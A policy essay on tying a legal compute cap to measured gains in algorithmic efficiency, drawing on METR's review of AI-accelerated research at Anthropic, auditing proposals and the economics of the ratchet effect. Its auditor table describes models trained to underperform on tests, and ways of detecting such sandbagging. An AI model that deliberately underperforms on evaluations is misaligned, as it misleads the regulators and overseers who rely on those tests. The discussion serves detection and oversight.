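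The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist interprets the public scores differently in a post written after the assessment came out (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration might be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, with coding assistants getting the credit because they improved at around the same time.

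The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI assistance is the cause, the rate could keep rising as the assistants improve. If Anthropic went through a change that OpenAI had already been through, there is less reason to expect another doubling. METR's case for the AI explanation rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers can't tell how well it rules out the second explanation.

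### From faster capability gains to an efficiency rate

Like any capability index, the AECI also rises when the company uses more compute, but the cap should be adjusted only for the part of the rise that comes from better methods. Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as it roughly does on the ECI. Let g be the efficiency growth rate before the acceleration, c the factor by which training compute grows in a year, and m the acceleration in capability.

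Effective compute used to grow by a factor of g × c a year. It now grows by (g × c)^m. If training compute still grows by c, better methods must supply the rest:

new efficiency growth rate = (g × c)^m / c

The table assumes that c is 4 because Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year. That spending also pays for experiments and serving customers, so the compute used to train a single model may be growing at a different rate.

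| Acceleration in the AECI | Source of the figure | New efficiency growth rate if the old one was 3× a year | If the old one was 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Lowest alternative analysis | 3.8× | 14× |
| 1.4× | Models from all developers | 8× | 44× |
| 1.5× | Bottom of the 95% interval | 10× | 63× |
| 1.9× | Main estimate | 28× | 280× |
| 2.8× | Top of the 95% interval | 260× | 7,700× |
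| 2.9× | Highest alternative analysis | 340× | 11,000× |

Cotra does a similar conversion and finds that compute multipliers must grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of capability gains. The formula gives a similar result. If the old rate was 10× a year, doubling the pace requires 400× a year, which is 2.6 orders of magnitude instead of one. The guess in *My picture of the present in AI* that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress would make the factor 2.3 to 2.7.

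If the main estimate is right and the old rate was 10×, a cap that kept falling at 10× would have been 28 times too loose for Anthropic after a year. But the assessment can't support any particular rate. In the last column, the 95% interval alone spans more than a factor of 100, while a regulator that measures once a year needs an estimate that is accurate to within a factor of two.

To narrow this, the regulator would need to know how much compute was used to train each model, including post-training, and to run it on the tests. It would also need to know how much Anthropic's scores rise when only compute changes, which requires families of models trained by one method at several sizes. Retesting with new private questions would show how much of the improvement came from training aimed at the benchmarks. Anthropic must already have nearly all of this information, apart from the retest results.

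### What a reader can still check

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to state when a finding depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which an adjustment rule needs.

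Outsiders cannot check some claims. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding and much of the evidence that AI assistance caused the speed-up. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

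The AECI chart is still public, and in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw it without trend lines, then with public models only, and then with separate lines for different model families. The author agrees that METR's data rule out a single jump at Mythos with no change afterwards. The data fit a jump followed by a more moderate acceleration quite well, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Readers can therefore test whether the trend depends on METR's choice of models, but they can't test the scores or find out how much compute produced them.

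According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, McCandlish largely agreed with METR and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was difficult to pin down. He accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them because he considered the missing evidence commercially sensitive and thought rivals could use it to speed up their own work.

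That is a fair argument for withholding a description of a training method, but a weaker one for withholding a single estimate of the yearly efficiency gain, especially if the estimate is a range. It is not a reason to refuse to give the estimate in confidence to a regulator that can keep it secret.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much private evidence a public summary can leave out. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements in its models.

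METR read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97×. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

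The public sentence correctly stated which side of the threshold the central estimate fell on, but it gave neither the estimate nor its uncertainty. Its wording was consistent with both 1.97× and 1.2×. Somebody setting a cap would make almost the same decision for 1.97× as for 2.03×, but might make a very different one for 1.2×.

The factor of two also matters in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress if it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning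 threshold.

Anthropic moved closer to that view within days. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. This was three months after the public report, long enough for efficiency to improve 1.8× at a rate of 10× a year.

### Why compute records do not reveal discoveries

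*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a regulator could detect private discoveries by watching how much compute a company uses for research. Barnett identified 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each one, he added up the compute for the experiments described in the original paper and recorded how powerful the hardware was.

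Many of the experiments used very little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 chip could perform in half a day at top speed. The experiments for the AdamW update rule took less than half as much. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to the hardware capacity of eight H100s.

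Part of that half matters little for a cap on FLOP. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation to test, mostly because they carry out the same mathematics in a way that suits the hardware better, which makes training faster without reducing the number of operations. If Barnett's half includes all nine, only about a third of the other 27 would have fitted under the GPT-2 limit. A third is still too many for a regulator to rely on compute records, because a discovery worth a large reduction in the cap could come from an experiment that looks like thousands of others, most of which fail.

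The study also understates how much compute research takes. It leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that each paper built on, and most of the later tests at larger scale. It covers no proprietary models and no post-training. Barnett counts every innovation equally, so his results don't show how much of the total efficiency gain came from innovations that took little compute to develop.

Compute records may become more informative over time. The compute needed for innovations that required a meaningful amount of it has grown by about 2.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 3.4×. If that continues, the typical innovation of this kind would take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Developers also have to confirm that a method works at scale before relying on it, and those confirmation runs are large enough to find. An auditor who wants early warning should ask for the results of the largest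 experiments, because compute use doesn't show whether they succeeded. Barnett concludes that limits on research compute would have to be very tight to slow progress.

### Confidential reports to a regulator

The simplest way to get access is to legally require companies to report in confidence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed reporting requirements for advanced models and large computing clusters in 2024, and METR's *Updates* lists the organisation's response, which dealt with security and adversarial testing. A rule designed for an indexed cap would require more information. Each company would report the compute behind every large model, released or not, and the date its staff began using it, as well as how the company's current recipe compares with a fixed reference recipe at several sizes.

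These reports would reveal gains months before release, and from every covered company at once. The regulator could combine them and publish only the new cap. Rivals could work out the efficiency figure from the cap, but one figure for the whole industry would reveal little about any company's methods.

The reports would be hard to compare unless the regulator prescribed the test, because companies measure their multipliers against their own baselines and at scales they choose. The regulator also couldn't simply combine the reported gains, because they would overlap, as the gains from the Transformer's parts did. And the reports wouldn't cover developers outside the rule, including small ones whose methods might be the most efficient.

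Someone also has to check the figures. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report. That could establish what the company knew in the autumn of 2026, but a cap that changes every few months needs a routine procedure for checking figures.

### Audited compute disclosures

Another proposal, from Lifland (2026) in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would have companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other chips.

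*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records a company would need to keep. The company would log each workload's chip-hours, chip type and time, along with the person or account responsible. Records of research jobs would also link to their code, their datasets and any further jobs they started. The company would convert chip-hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the work into categories using AI classifiers and human reviewers, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of the projects it says do not advance capabilities.

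The logs would help measure efficiency mainly by providing a reliable figure for training compute. An analyst could use them to trace a model's pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, instead of guessing how many chips the developer used and how fully it used them. That would remove one of the largest errors in estimates from released models and let the regulator count compute the same way for the index and the cap.

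The logs contain no measure of capability, so nobody can calculate an efficiency gain from them without also testing the models. The published totals would be even less useful, because they combine many projects. If a company used 60% of its compute for research in two successive years, its disclosure would look the same whether its methods improved 3× or 100× in the second year.

Dean and Larsen think that a company determined to mislead could defeat the basic version, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. An error of that size would have little effect on a calculated rate, but it could hide a training run that exceeds the cap. At top speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks, and 6% of that is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or seven times a cap of 10²⁴.

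Lifland also describes a problem for any index based on released models. If a rule delays large training runs but lets research continue, better methods accumulate without appearing in any model, which he calls a software overhang. The measured rate of efficiency gains would look low until a company used the methods together, and efficiency would then seem to jump. Evidence from the company's internal experiments could reveal the build-up, while compute logs would show only that research was continuing.

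Nobody has yet tested such an audit fully at a leading company. METR's assessment originally included a check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped it before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Resident evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can ask questions that a reporting form would not include. METR could compare unreleased models, ask researchers what a measurement meant, and check the company's summary against the underlying figures. The 1.97× figure probably would not have become known any other way.

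For a cap, evaluators could go further and supervise a direct test. The company would use its current recipe to train models of several sizes on its own machines, and the evaluators would compare them with stored results from the reference recipe. They would report only the efficiency gain at each size outside the company. This would solve the main problem with a public test, that outsiders don't know the company's methods, and would also measure how the gain changes with scale. The test would still miss any discovery the company left out of the recipe it submitted, so the evaluators would also need to see the recipe for its largest recent run.

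The value of an outside review depends heavily on the terms of access. For METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered Anthropic's February report, the evaluators saw some of the unpublished evidence through other projects but did not judge whether the company had been right to leave it out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the power to veto their review, though it made no redactions. By November, METR could at least tell readers where redactions had affected its findings.

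Companies gave all of this access voluntarily. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A law could give evaluators a right to specified data and have someone other than the company decide what to publish.

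Secrets are also easier to steal when more people hold them. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a body holding the recipes of every leading company would be a far more attractive target. Leaving the data on the companies' machines, as in the supervised test, would reduce that risk.

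The cost is small compared with that of a training run. Keeping evaluators at six companies permanently, at METR's level of staffing, would take 15 people. METR published its findings 12 weeks after starting work. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, a 12-week delay makes a cap 1.7 times too loose. Evaluators already in place could report much faster if the tests and data were agreed in advance.

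## Guarding the index against developers who understate their efficiency

The companies that know most about efficiency gains are the ones the cap restricts. If a company reports that it can train equally capable models with a third of the compute, the regulator has a reason to cut the cap to a third of its current level. Some companies will therefore prefer not to report such gains, and even honest staff will be tempted to choose the lower of two defensible estimates.

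### The ratchet effect

Factory managers in centrally planned economies faced a similar choice. Beating a target earned a manager a reward that year but a higher target the next, which gave the manager a reason to produce less than the factory could. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes this way of setting targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. Economists call the resulting loss of effort the ratchet effect.

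Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole analyse the problem over two periods in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983). The planner sees how much a firm produces but not how productive it could be. After the first period the planner revises the firm's terms, and cannot promise in advance to ignore what it learned. A productive firm earns more in the second period if the planner still thinks it may be unproductive, so it may deliberately produce less in the first. The planner can sometimes persuade the firm to reveal that it is productive, but may have to offer first-period terms that would otherwise be too generous.

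A regulator with an indexed cap is even less able to make promises than the planner, because the rule exists to respond to efficiency gains.

### A two-period example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to every developer, and one developer finds a method that makes training three times as efficient. Using it fully is worth $1 billion in profit per period, with $600 million from having a more capable model, regardless of what rivals sell, and $400 million from having a better model than theirs. If the regulator learns of the gain in the first period, it cuts the cap to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the second. The developer could instead use the method secretly, but it would then lose half of the first period's benefit, for example by delaying a release or selling a weakened model.

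| What the developer does | Profit in first period ($ million) | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the gain, and only its own cap falls | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reveals the gain, everyone's cap falls, and rivals lack the method | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Reveals the gain, everyone's cap falls, and rivals have copied the method | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Leaves the method unused until the second period | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
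| Uses the method secretly, then openly | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

If everyone's cap falls, the developer's effective compute returns to 10²⁵ FLOP, so it loses the $600 million. But rivals without the method have only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the developer still has three times as much as they do and keeps the $400 million. Not using the method only delays the profit. Using it secretly is the most profitable option, and the developer then trains with an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the second period, three times what the regulator intended.

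More generally, let A be the benefit of a better model in itself, B the benefit of being ahead of rivals, and h the share of the total that the developer keeps while concealing the gain. If everyone's cap falls and rivals lack the method, the developer earns

revealing: (A + B) + B

concealing: h(A + B) + (A + B)

so concealment pays when

h > B / (A + B)

In the example, the developer therefore does better by hiding the gain if it can still keep more than 40% of the benefit. A company has little reason to hide a gain if it mainly wants to stay ahead of its rivals, and more reason if its customers would buy more simply because its models had improved.

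If only the reporting developer's cap falls, a developer benefits from concealing its efficiency for any h above zero. Setting each developer's cap by its own efficiency would be the most precise way to hold all developers to the same effective compute, but it would also give them the strongest reason to mislead the regulator.

### What an auditor should look for

A developer can understate its efficiency in several ways, most of which need no false statement.

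| Practice | Effect on the index | What an auditor should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Dates the gain too late | Finished models that staff already use but that have no release date |
| Testing with weak prompts, few tools or little inference compute | Makes the model look less capable | Official scores well below those shown to customers or used internally |
| Training a model to do badly on certain tests | Makes the model look less capable | A large jump in scores after brief extra training on the same skill |
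| Overstating training compute | Makes the model look more expensive to train | Failed or unrelated runs in the model's total, and totals that don't match the logs |
| Classifying efficiency work as something else | Leaves the gain out of reports | Projects labelled as safety or infrastructure whose results later enter a training recipe |
| Keeping the best recipe for internal models | Makes released models a poor guide | Differences between the recipe the company submits and that of its largest recent run |

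Weak testing is hard to detect because it doesn't have to lower the score by much. Three ECI points correspond to about a doubling of compute, so a developer could hide a threefold efficiency gain by lowering the score about five points. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is wider than that. Lifland and colleagues think auditors would probably catch deliberate underperformance on tests of AI research skills if they fine-tuned the model on such tasks and had AI systems review the company's research for signs of it.

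A cap limits how much developers can overstate their compute. A developer that trained at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁵ could report up to about three times the true figure, but one that trained right at the cap can't report more than it used without appearing to violate the cap. It would have to understate the model's capability instead.

Classification is harder to police, because the categories overlap. A team that finds a way to train a safety classifier with less compute may have found a way to do the same for any model. Dean and Larsen say it is hard to draw a crisp boundary around work that advances capabilities, and warn that misclassification can happen without explicit deception. They recommend that each company state that it isn't misclassifying work, and that it isn't doing prohibited work on outside compute.

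Every practice in the table except deliberately training a model to fail can have an innocent explanation. A company may delay a release for safety testing, or test a cheap model at a low inference setting because that is how customers will use it. An auditor should therefore look for patterns, such as releases that repeatedly come just after a measurement date. Measuring on unannounced dates would make such timing harder. Documents written for other purposes, such as promotion applications and requests for more chips, can also help, because researchers have every reason to claim credit for efficiency gains in them.

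### Why a developer might reveal a gain anyway

Companies compete for customers by advertising what their models can do, so understating capability in public costs them sales. They also want investors to believe they are improving quickly. Anthropic, for example, has told investors that it met its threshold for accelerated progress, and has volunteered an upper limit on the compute behind most of its 2026 models. A rival may also release an equally capable model trained with less compute, in which case the index registers the gain even though the first developer gave up sales to hide its method.

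A further motive comes from regulation itself. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a regulator that tightens an environmental standard as companies find cheaper ways to comply. A company that innovates then faces a stricter standard (the ratchet effect), but that standard may hurt its rivals more. Puller calls this raising rivals' costs, and it is the same advantage as the $400 million in the example.

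In his simulation, a monopolist innovates at a level of 0.12 if the regulator commits to a standard in advance, and not at all if the regulator can tighten it afterwards. With two competing companies, the levels are 0.10 and 0.08, so competition removes most of the ratchet effect. This holds only if companies can keep their methods to themselves. When 40% of each company's technology spills over to the other, innovation falls to 0.04, and at 80% it falls to zero. AI methods do spread through published papers, staff who change jobs and the study of released models.

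Puller gives real cases of both motives. Analysts have accused American carmakers of deliberately slowing their work on emissions technology in the 1970s to delay stricter rules. Whirlpool, by contrast, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher standards. DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and supported worldwide limits on the old ones. Anthropic's support for a lower regulatory threshold could have a similar motive, though it also fits the safety reasons the company gives.

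The simulation uses one set of simple equations, and Puller warns that the results are sensitive to them. It also assumes that the regulator can see every innovation, so a company in the model can avoid a stricter standard only by not innovating. An AI developer can also innovate and hide the result, which was the most profitable choice in the two-period example.

Experiments also suggest that competition helps. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market, and almost none when there was. But competition in a labour market gives workers and employers other partners to choose from, while an AI company can't switch regulators without moving to another country. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) found no ratchet effect among executives in survey data, even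 though good results led to higher targets. The evidence against a ratchet effect was stronger where employers could make credible long-term commitments, which the regulator of an indexed cap can't do.

Developers will probably have a commercial motive strong enough to make them reveal the capabilities of released models, because hiding those is expensive. They will probably conceal their training compute, unreleased models and recipes. Customers don't need to know any of these, and companies already keep most of them secret without a cap. Companies' recent openness about compute is only weak evidence of what they would do under a cap, since Anthropic's disclosures did not reduce the compute it could legally use.

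### Falling price caps

British regulators have tried to avoid the ratchet effect by fixing the rate of tightening in advance. Stephen Littlechild proposed the method in 1983 for the privatisation of British Telecom. His formula, RPI − X, lets a company raise its prices each year by no more than retail price inflation (RPI) minus X. *RPI-X Regulation*, from the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation, defines X as the expected improvement in efficiency. If inflation is 5% and X is 3%, prices may rise by up to 2%. A company that cuts its costs faster than X keeps the difference until the next review, typically for five years, so it has no reason to hide its progress before then.

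A compute cap could work in the same way, by falling at a rate fixed in law regardless of what developers report. The adjustment rule's projection between measurements already works this way, which is another reason to include it. The ratchet effect returns only when the regulator compares the schedule with the evidence.

Three differences make it risky to rely on a fixed rate for long. The first is the size of the possible error. Britain's energy regulator currently assumes that network companies become 1% more efficient each year, while the competition authority provisionally used 0.7% for water companies, according to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. Over five years, the gap between those rates adds up to 1.5%. If a legislature assumed that AI training became 10× as efficient each year and the true rate was 20×, the cap would be 32 times too loose after five years.

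Governments also find it hard to leave a fixed rate alone. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, Littlechild (2024) recalls that the Treasury wanted an X of 3% to 5% for BT, perhaps even 7.5%, while the company wanted zero or at most 1%. They took about 15 months to agree on 3%. Littlechild later became the electricity regulator, and newspapers attacked him for not ending companies' high profits sooner. He had already proposed unprecedented price cuts for 12 regional companies, but he reopened the review and tightened their caps. In a lecture outline, Littlechild (2024) places that decision after a takeover bid for one of the companies, Northern Electric, and heavy media criticism. A developer that expects a regulator to give way like this has a reason to hide its gains even while the rate is officially fixed.

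The most important difference is that a developer that beats the assumed rate can legally train a model that the cap was supposed to prevent. When an electricity company beats its X, its customers only pay somewhat more than they need to for a few years.

### Yardstick competition

A regulator can also weaken the ratchet effect by setting each company's limit from the performance of other companies. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes this for monopolies that do the same work in different places, such as hospitals or local utilities. The price a company may charge depends on the costs of identical companies elsewhere. Its own costs don't affect its price, so it keeps everything it saves and has no reason to waste money or hide a saving.

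The regulator could set each developer's compute cap by dividing the original limit by the largest efficiency gain among that developer's rivals. It could instead set one cap for all developers, based on the largest gain it has verified at any company. The table compares the two options for three developers when the regulator intends to allow 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

| Developer | True gain | Effective compute allowed with a cap based on rivals | With a common cap, if all are honest | With a common cap, if A conceals its lead |
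|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| B | 6× | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| C | 5× | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |

The yardstick removes A's reason to hide its efficiency, but gives the most efficient developer the loosest cap. A's rivals have gained only 6×, so A may train with 1.7 times the effective compute that the regulator intended. If B reports honestly, A can get at most that much under the common cap, and only by hiding its lead completely. The common cap is therefore at least as safe as the yardstick in this example, and is tighter unless A hides its whole lead.

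The yardstick also gives developers a reason to exaggerate, because a larger reported gain tightens only their rivals' caps. Exaggeration is easier to check than understatement, since the regulator can refuse to count any gain that a developer hasn't demonstrated.

Shleifer's method works best when the companies are alike. He extends it to companies that differ in ways the regulator can observe, but AI developers differ mainly in methods they keep secret. *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect* reports that using peers' past results to set targets can reduce the ratchet effect. Its evidence comes from 354 units of a government agency, which all did similar work helping the long-term unemployed find jobs. *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* (Meyer and Vickers, 1997) shows that comparisons can also make incentives worse over time.

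A small group of companies can also agree to hold back together. Between June 2009 and October 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen Group met regularly to discuss technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021) reports that they could clean it better than the law required but colluded to avoid competing on this. Part of the agreement covered the size of the tanks for AdBlue, the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides. If the leading AI developers made a similar agreement, both the yardstick and the common cap would fail.

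A common cap based on the best verified result still limits what a single company can gain by understating its efficiency. If the next most efficient developer reports honestly, the error can't exceed the leader's advantage over that developer. If the leader is less than twice as efficient as that developer, the error stays within the factor of two that the cap can tolerate, although it leaves less room for other errors. The disadvantage is that less efficient developers get less effective compute than intended. C, in the table, gets only half the intended amount, and would have good reason to complain if A's figure turned out to be a mistake.

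### Penalties, inspections and rewards

The expected fine has to exceed the extra profit from hiding an efficiency gain. In the two-period example, a developer under a common cap earns $100 million more by using the gain secretly than by revealing it. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the fine has to exceed $500 million. With a separate cap for each developer, hiding the gain earns $500 million more, so the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion.

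Southern Water, an English utility, shows how a penalty can be too small to deter cheating. The water regulator, Ofwat (2019), found that staff, including senior managers, had prevented wastewater sampling meant to check whether sewage works were meeting their environmental permits, which hid the works' true performance. The company had to correct its figures for 2010 to 2017 and return £91.2 million to customers, reflecting the penalties it had avoided. Ofwat set a further penalty of £37.7 million, nearly all of which the company paid as rebates. On these sums alone, cheating would have been profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above about 70%. The law limited the fine to 10% of the relevant turnover, or about £56 million. Even at that maximum, the chance would have had to be more than 60% to make cheating unprofitable. An earlier fine had not prevented the misconduct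 either. IEMA's *Southern Water punished over 'shocking' wastewater spills* notes that Ofwat fined the company £20.3 million in 2007 over conduct that let it raise prices too much.

The irregularities emerged in November 2017, when the company was collecting material for a detailed information request from Ofwat. Seven years of false data would make an efficiency index worthless, and a later fine could not undo the training of a model. Regular demands for the underlying records are therefore more useful than large penalties alone.

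Liability for false statements also doesn't cover a company that says nothing, so the law would have to require a statement, such as a senior executive's certificate that the company knows of no tested method more than 1.5 times as efficient as the recipe it submitted. Dean and Larsen would put compute disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect chief executives and boards who are answerable for the figures to check them more carefully, but note that staff could still deceive them. A certificate might also encourage a company not to measure a gain, so that its executives could truthfully say they didn't know of it. It would be hard to avoid measuring for long, because developers need those measurements before they commit to a large run.

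Random re-testing makes detection more likely. If inspectors choose one in four of a company's models each quarter, a model has a 68% chance of being chosen at least once in a year. If each re-test has only a 50% chance of detecting an understatement, the chance of discovery within the year falls to 41%. Re-testing also can't reveal a method that the company never submitted. Inspectors should test the version that customers or staff actually use, with their own prompts and inference budget. They could also repeat a training recipe on a small scale. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10²² FLOP, or 1% of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, costs about $7,000. Access is a bigger obstacle than price, since inspectors need the recipe and permission to fine-tune the model.

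Employees can reveal an efficient training method that their company hides. Lifland and colleagues suggest that employee interviews, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how companies divide their compute. For an efficiency index, the law would also have to let employees describe trade secrets to the regulator. This approach costs little, but many employees own shares that would lose value if the cap tightened, and a company can limit knowledge of its best method to a few people.

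Rewards for disclosure can break up an agreement to conceal. Daimler revealed the carmakers' cartel and paid no fine, as PBS's *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion* (2021) reports. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, model two identical companies under yardstick regulation and find that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the one that tells the truth. A regulator could offer immunity to the first developer that reports collusion, although that developer would then go unpunished for its own part in it.

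Rewarding a company for reporting its own discoveries is more difficult. A document published by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes extra rewards that regulators give the most efficient companies, on top of what they keep under RPI − X, to avoid discouraging innovation. Under a compute cap, the obvious reward is to let the discoverer keep the old limit for a while. In the two-period example, a sixth of a period, or one month if periods last six months, would make up the $100 million difference. But during that month the company could train with three times the intended effective compute. A cash payment would avoid this, but it would also pay companies to look for more efficiency gains, speeding up the progress that the cap has to offset.

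## Setting the cap under uncertainty, and what to do if the index fails

Even if every developer reported honestly, the regulator would still have to turn an uncertain rate into a single cap. Suppose the cap starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and the regulator adopts Anson Ho's estimate, a median of 10× a year with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 50×. A year later, the cap that holds capability constant is 10²⁴ FLOP if the median is right, 5 × 10²⁴ if the rate is 2×, and 2 × 10²³ if it is 50×, a 25-fold range.

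### Choosing a percentile

The rates of 2× and 50× are each a factor of five from 10×, so a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.55 orders of magnitude, fits the estimate well. The regulator can use this curve to find the rate at any percentile. For example, there is a 75% chance that the true rate is lower than the rate at the 75th percentile.

Which percentile to use depends on how much worse a loose cap is than a tight one. Let k be the harm from a cap that is too loose by some factor, divided by the cost of a cap that is too tight by the same factor. If the regulator assumes the rate at percentile p (written as a fraction), the cap is too loose with probability 1 − p and too tight with probability p. Lowering the cap a little further is worthwhile as long as k(1 − p) is greater than p, so the regulator should stop at

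p = k / (k + 1)

| Harm of a loose cap compared with an equally tight one (k) | Percentile | Assumed rate | Cap after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10th | 2× a year | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Equal | 50th | 10× | 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 75th | 23× | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| 9 times | 90th | 50× | 2 × 10²³ |
| 19 times | 95th | 79× | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 99 times | 99th | 190× | 5.4 × 10²² |

The last two rows are the least reliable because they depend on the shape of the curve outside Ho's 80% interval, where he gave no estimate.

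The formula also assumes that harm grows steadily as the cap loosens, but most of the harm might come at once, when somebody trains a sufficiently dangerous model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. A threefold error might do no harm if the starting cap was far below the dangerous level, but could be disastrous if there was no margin. The legislature should therefore choose the percentile and the starting cap together.

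Frequent, accurate measurement makes the choice of percentile less important. If the regulator assumes the median rate and doesn't measure again for a year, the cap has only a 42% chance of still being within a factor of two of the correct level. The chance is 73% after six months and 97% after three.

### What each kind of error costs

People who fear superintelligence would choose a very high percentile. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They also think governments have to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well. A model that could automate AI research might discover more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on hardware.

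Others think that slowing down too much is itself dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports pacing but calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. IFP, a US think tank, lists faster economic growth and new cures among the benefits that a slowdown could delay. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks the United States' lead over China is too short for it to slow down that long alone, so he wants to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

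How much the United States would lose is also disputed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the loss would be small, because the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China and this advantage becomes more valuable as AI improves. He considers several ways the argument could fail, including China pooling its compute and export controls breaking down. His argument is weaker for a national cap on training runs, which would stop American companies from using their extra chips to train larger models. If American law limited them to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a foreign developer could exceed that with very modest hardware.

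A tight cap is also risky if it doesn't last. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they were allowed to. Suppose efficiency grows 10× in the first year, the cap correctly falls to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the legislature then repeals it. A company with enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP could train with an effective compute of 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times what the cap had allowed. A slightly looser cap that survives for years could therefore be safer than a strict one that the next government repeals.

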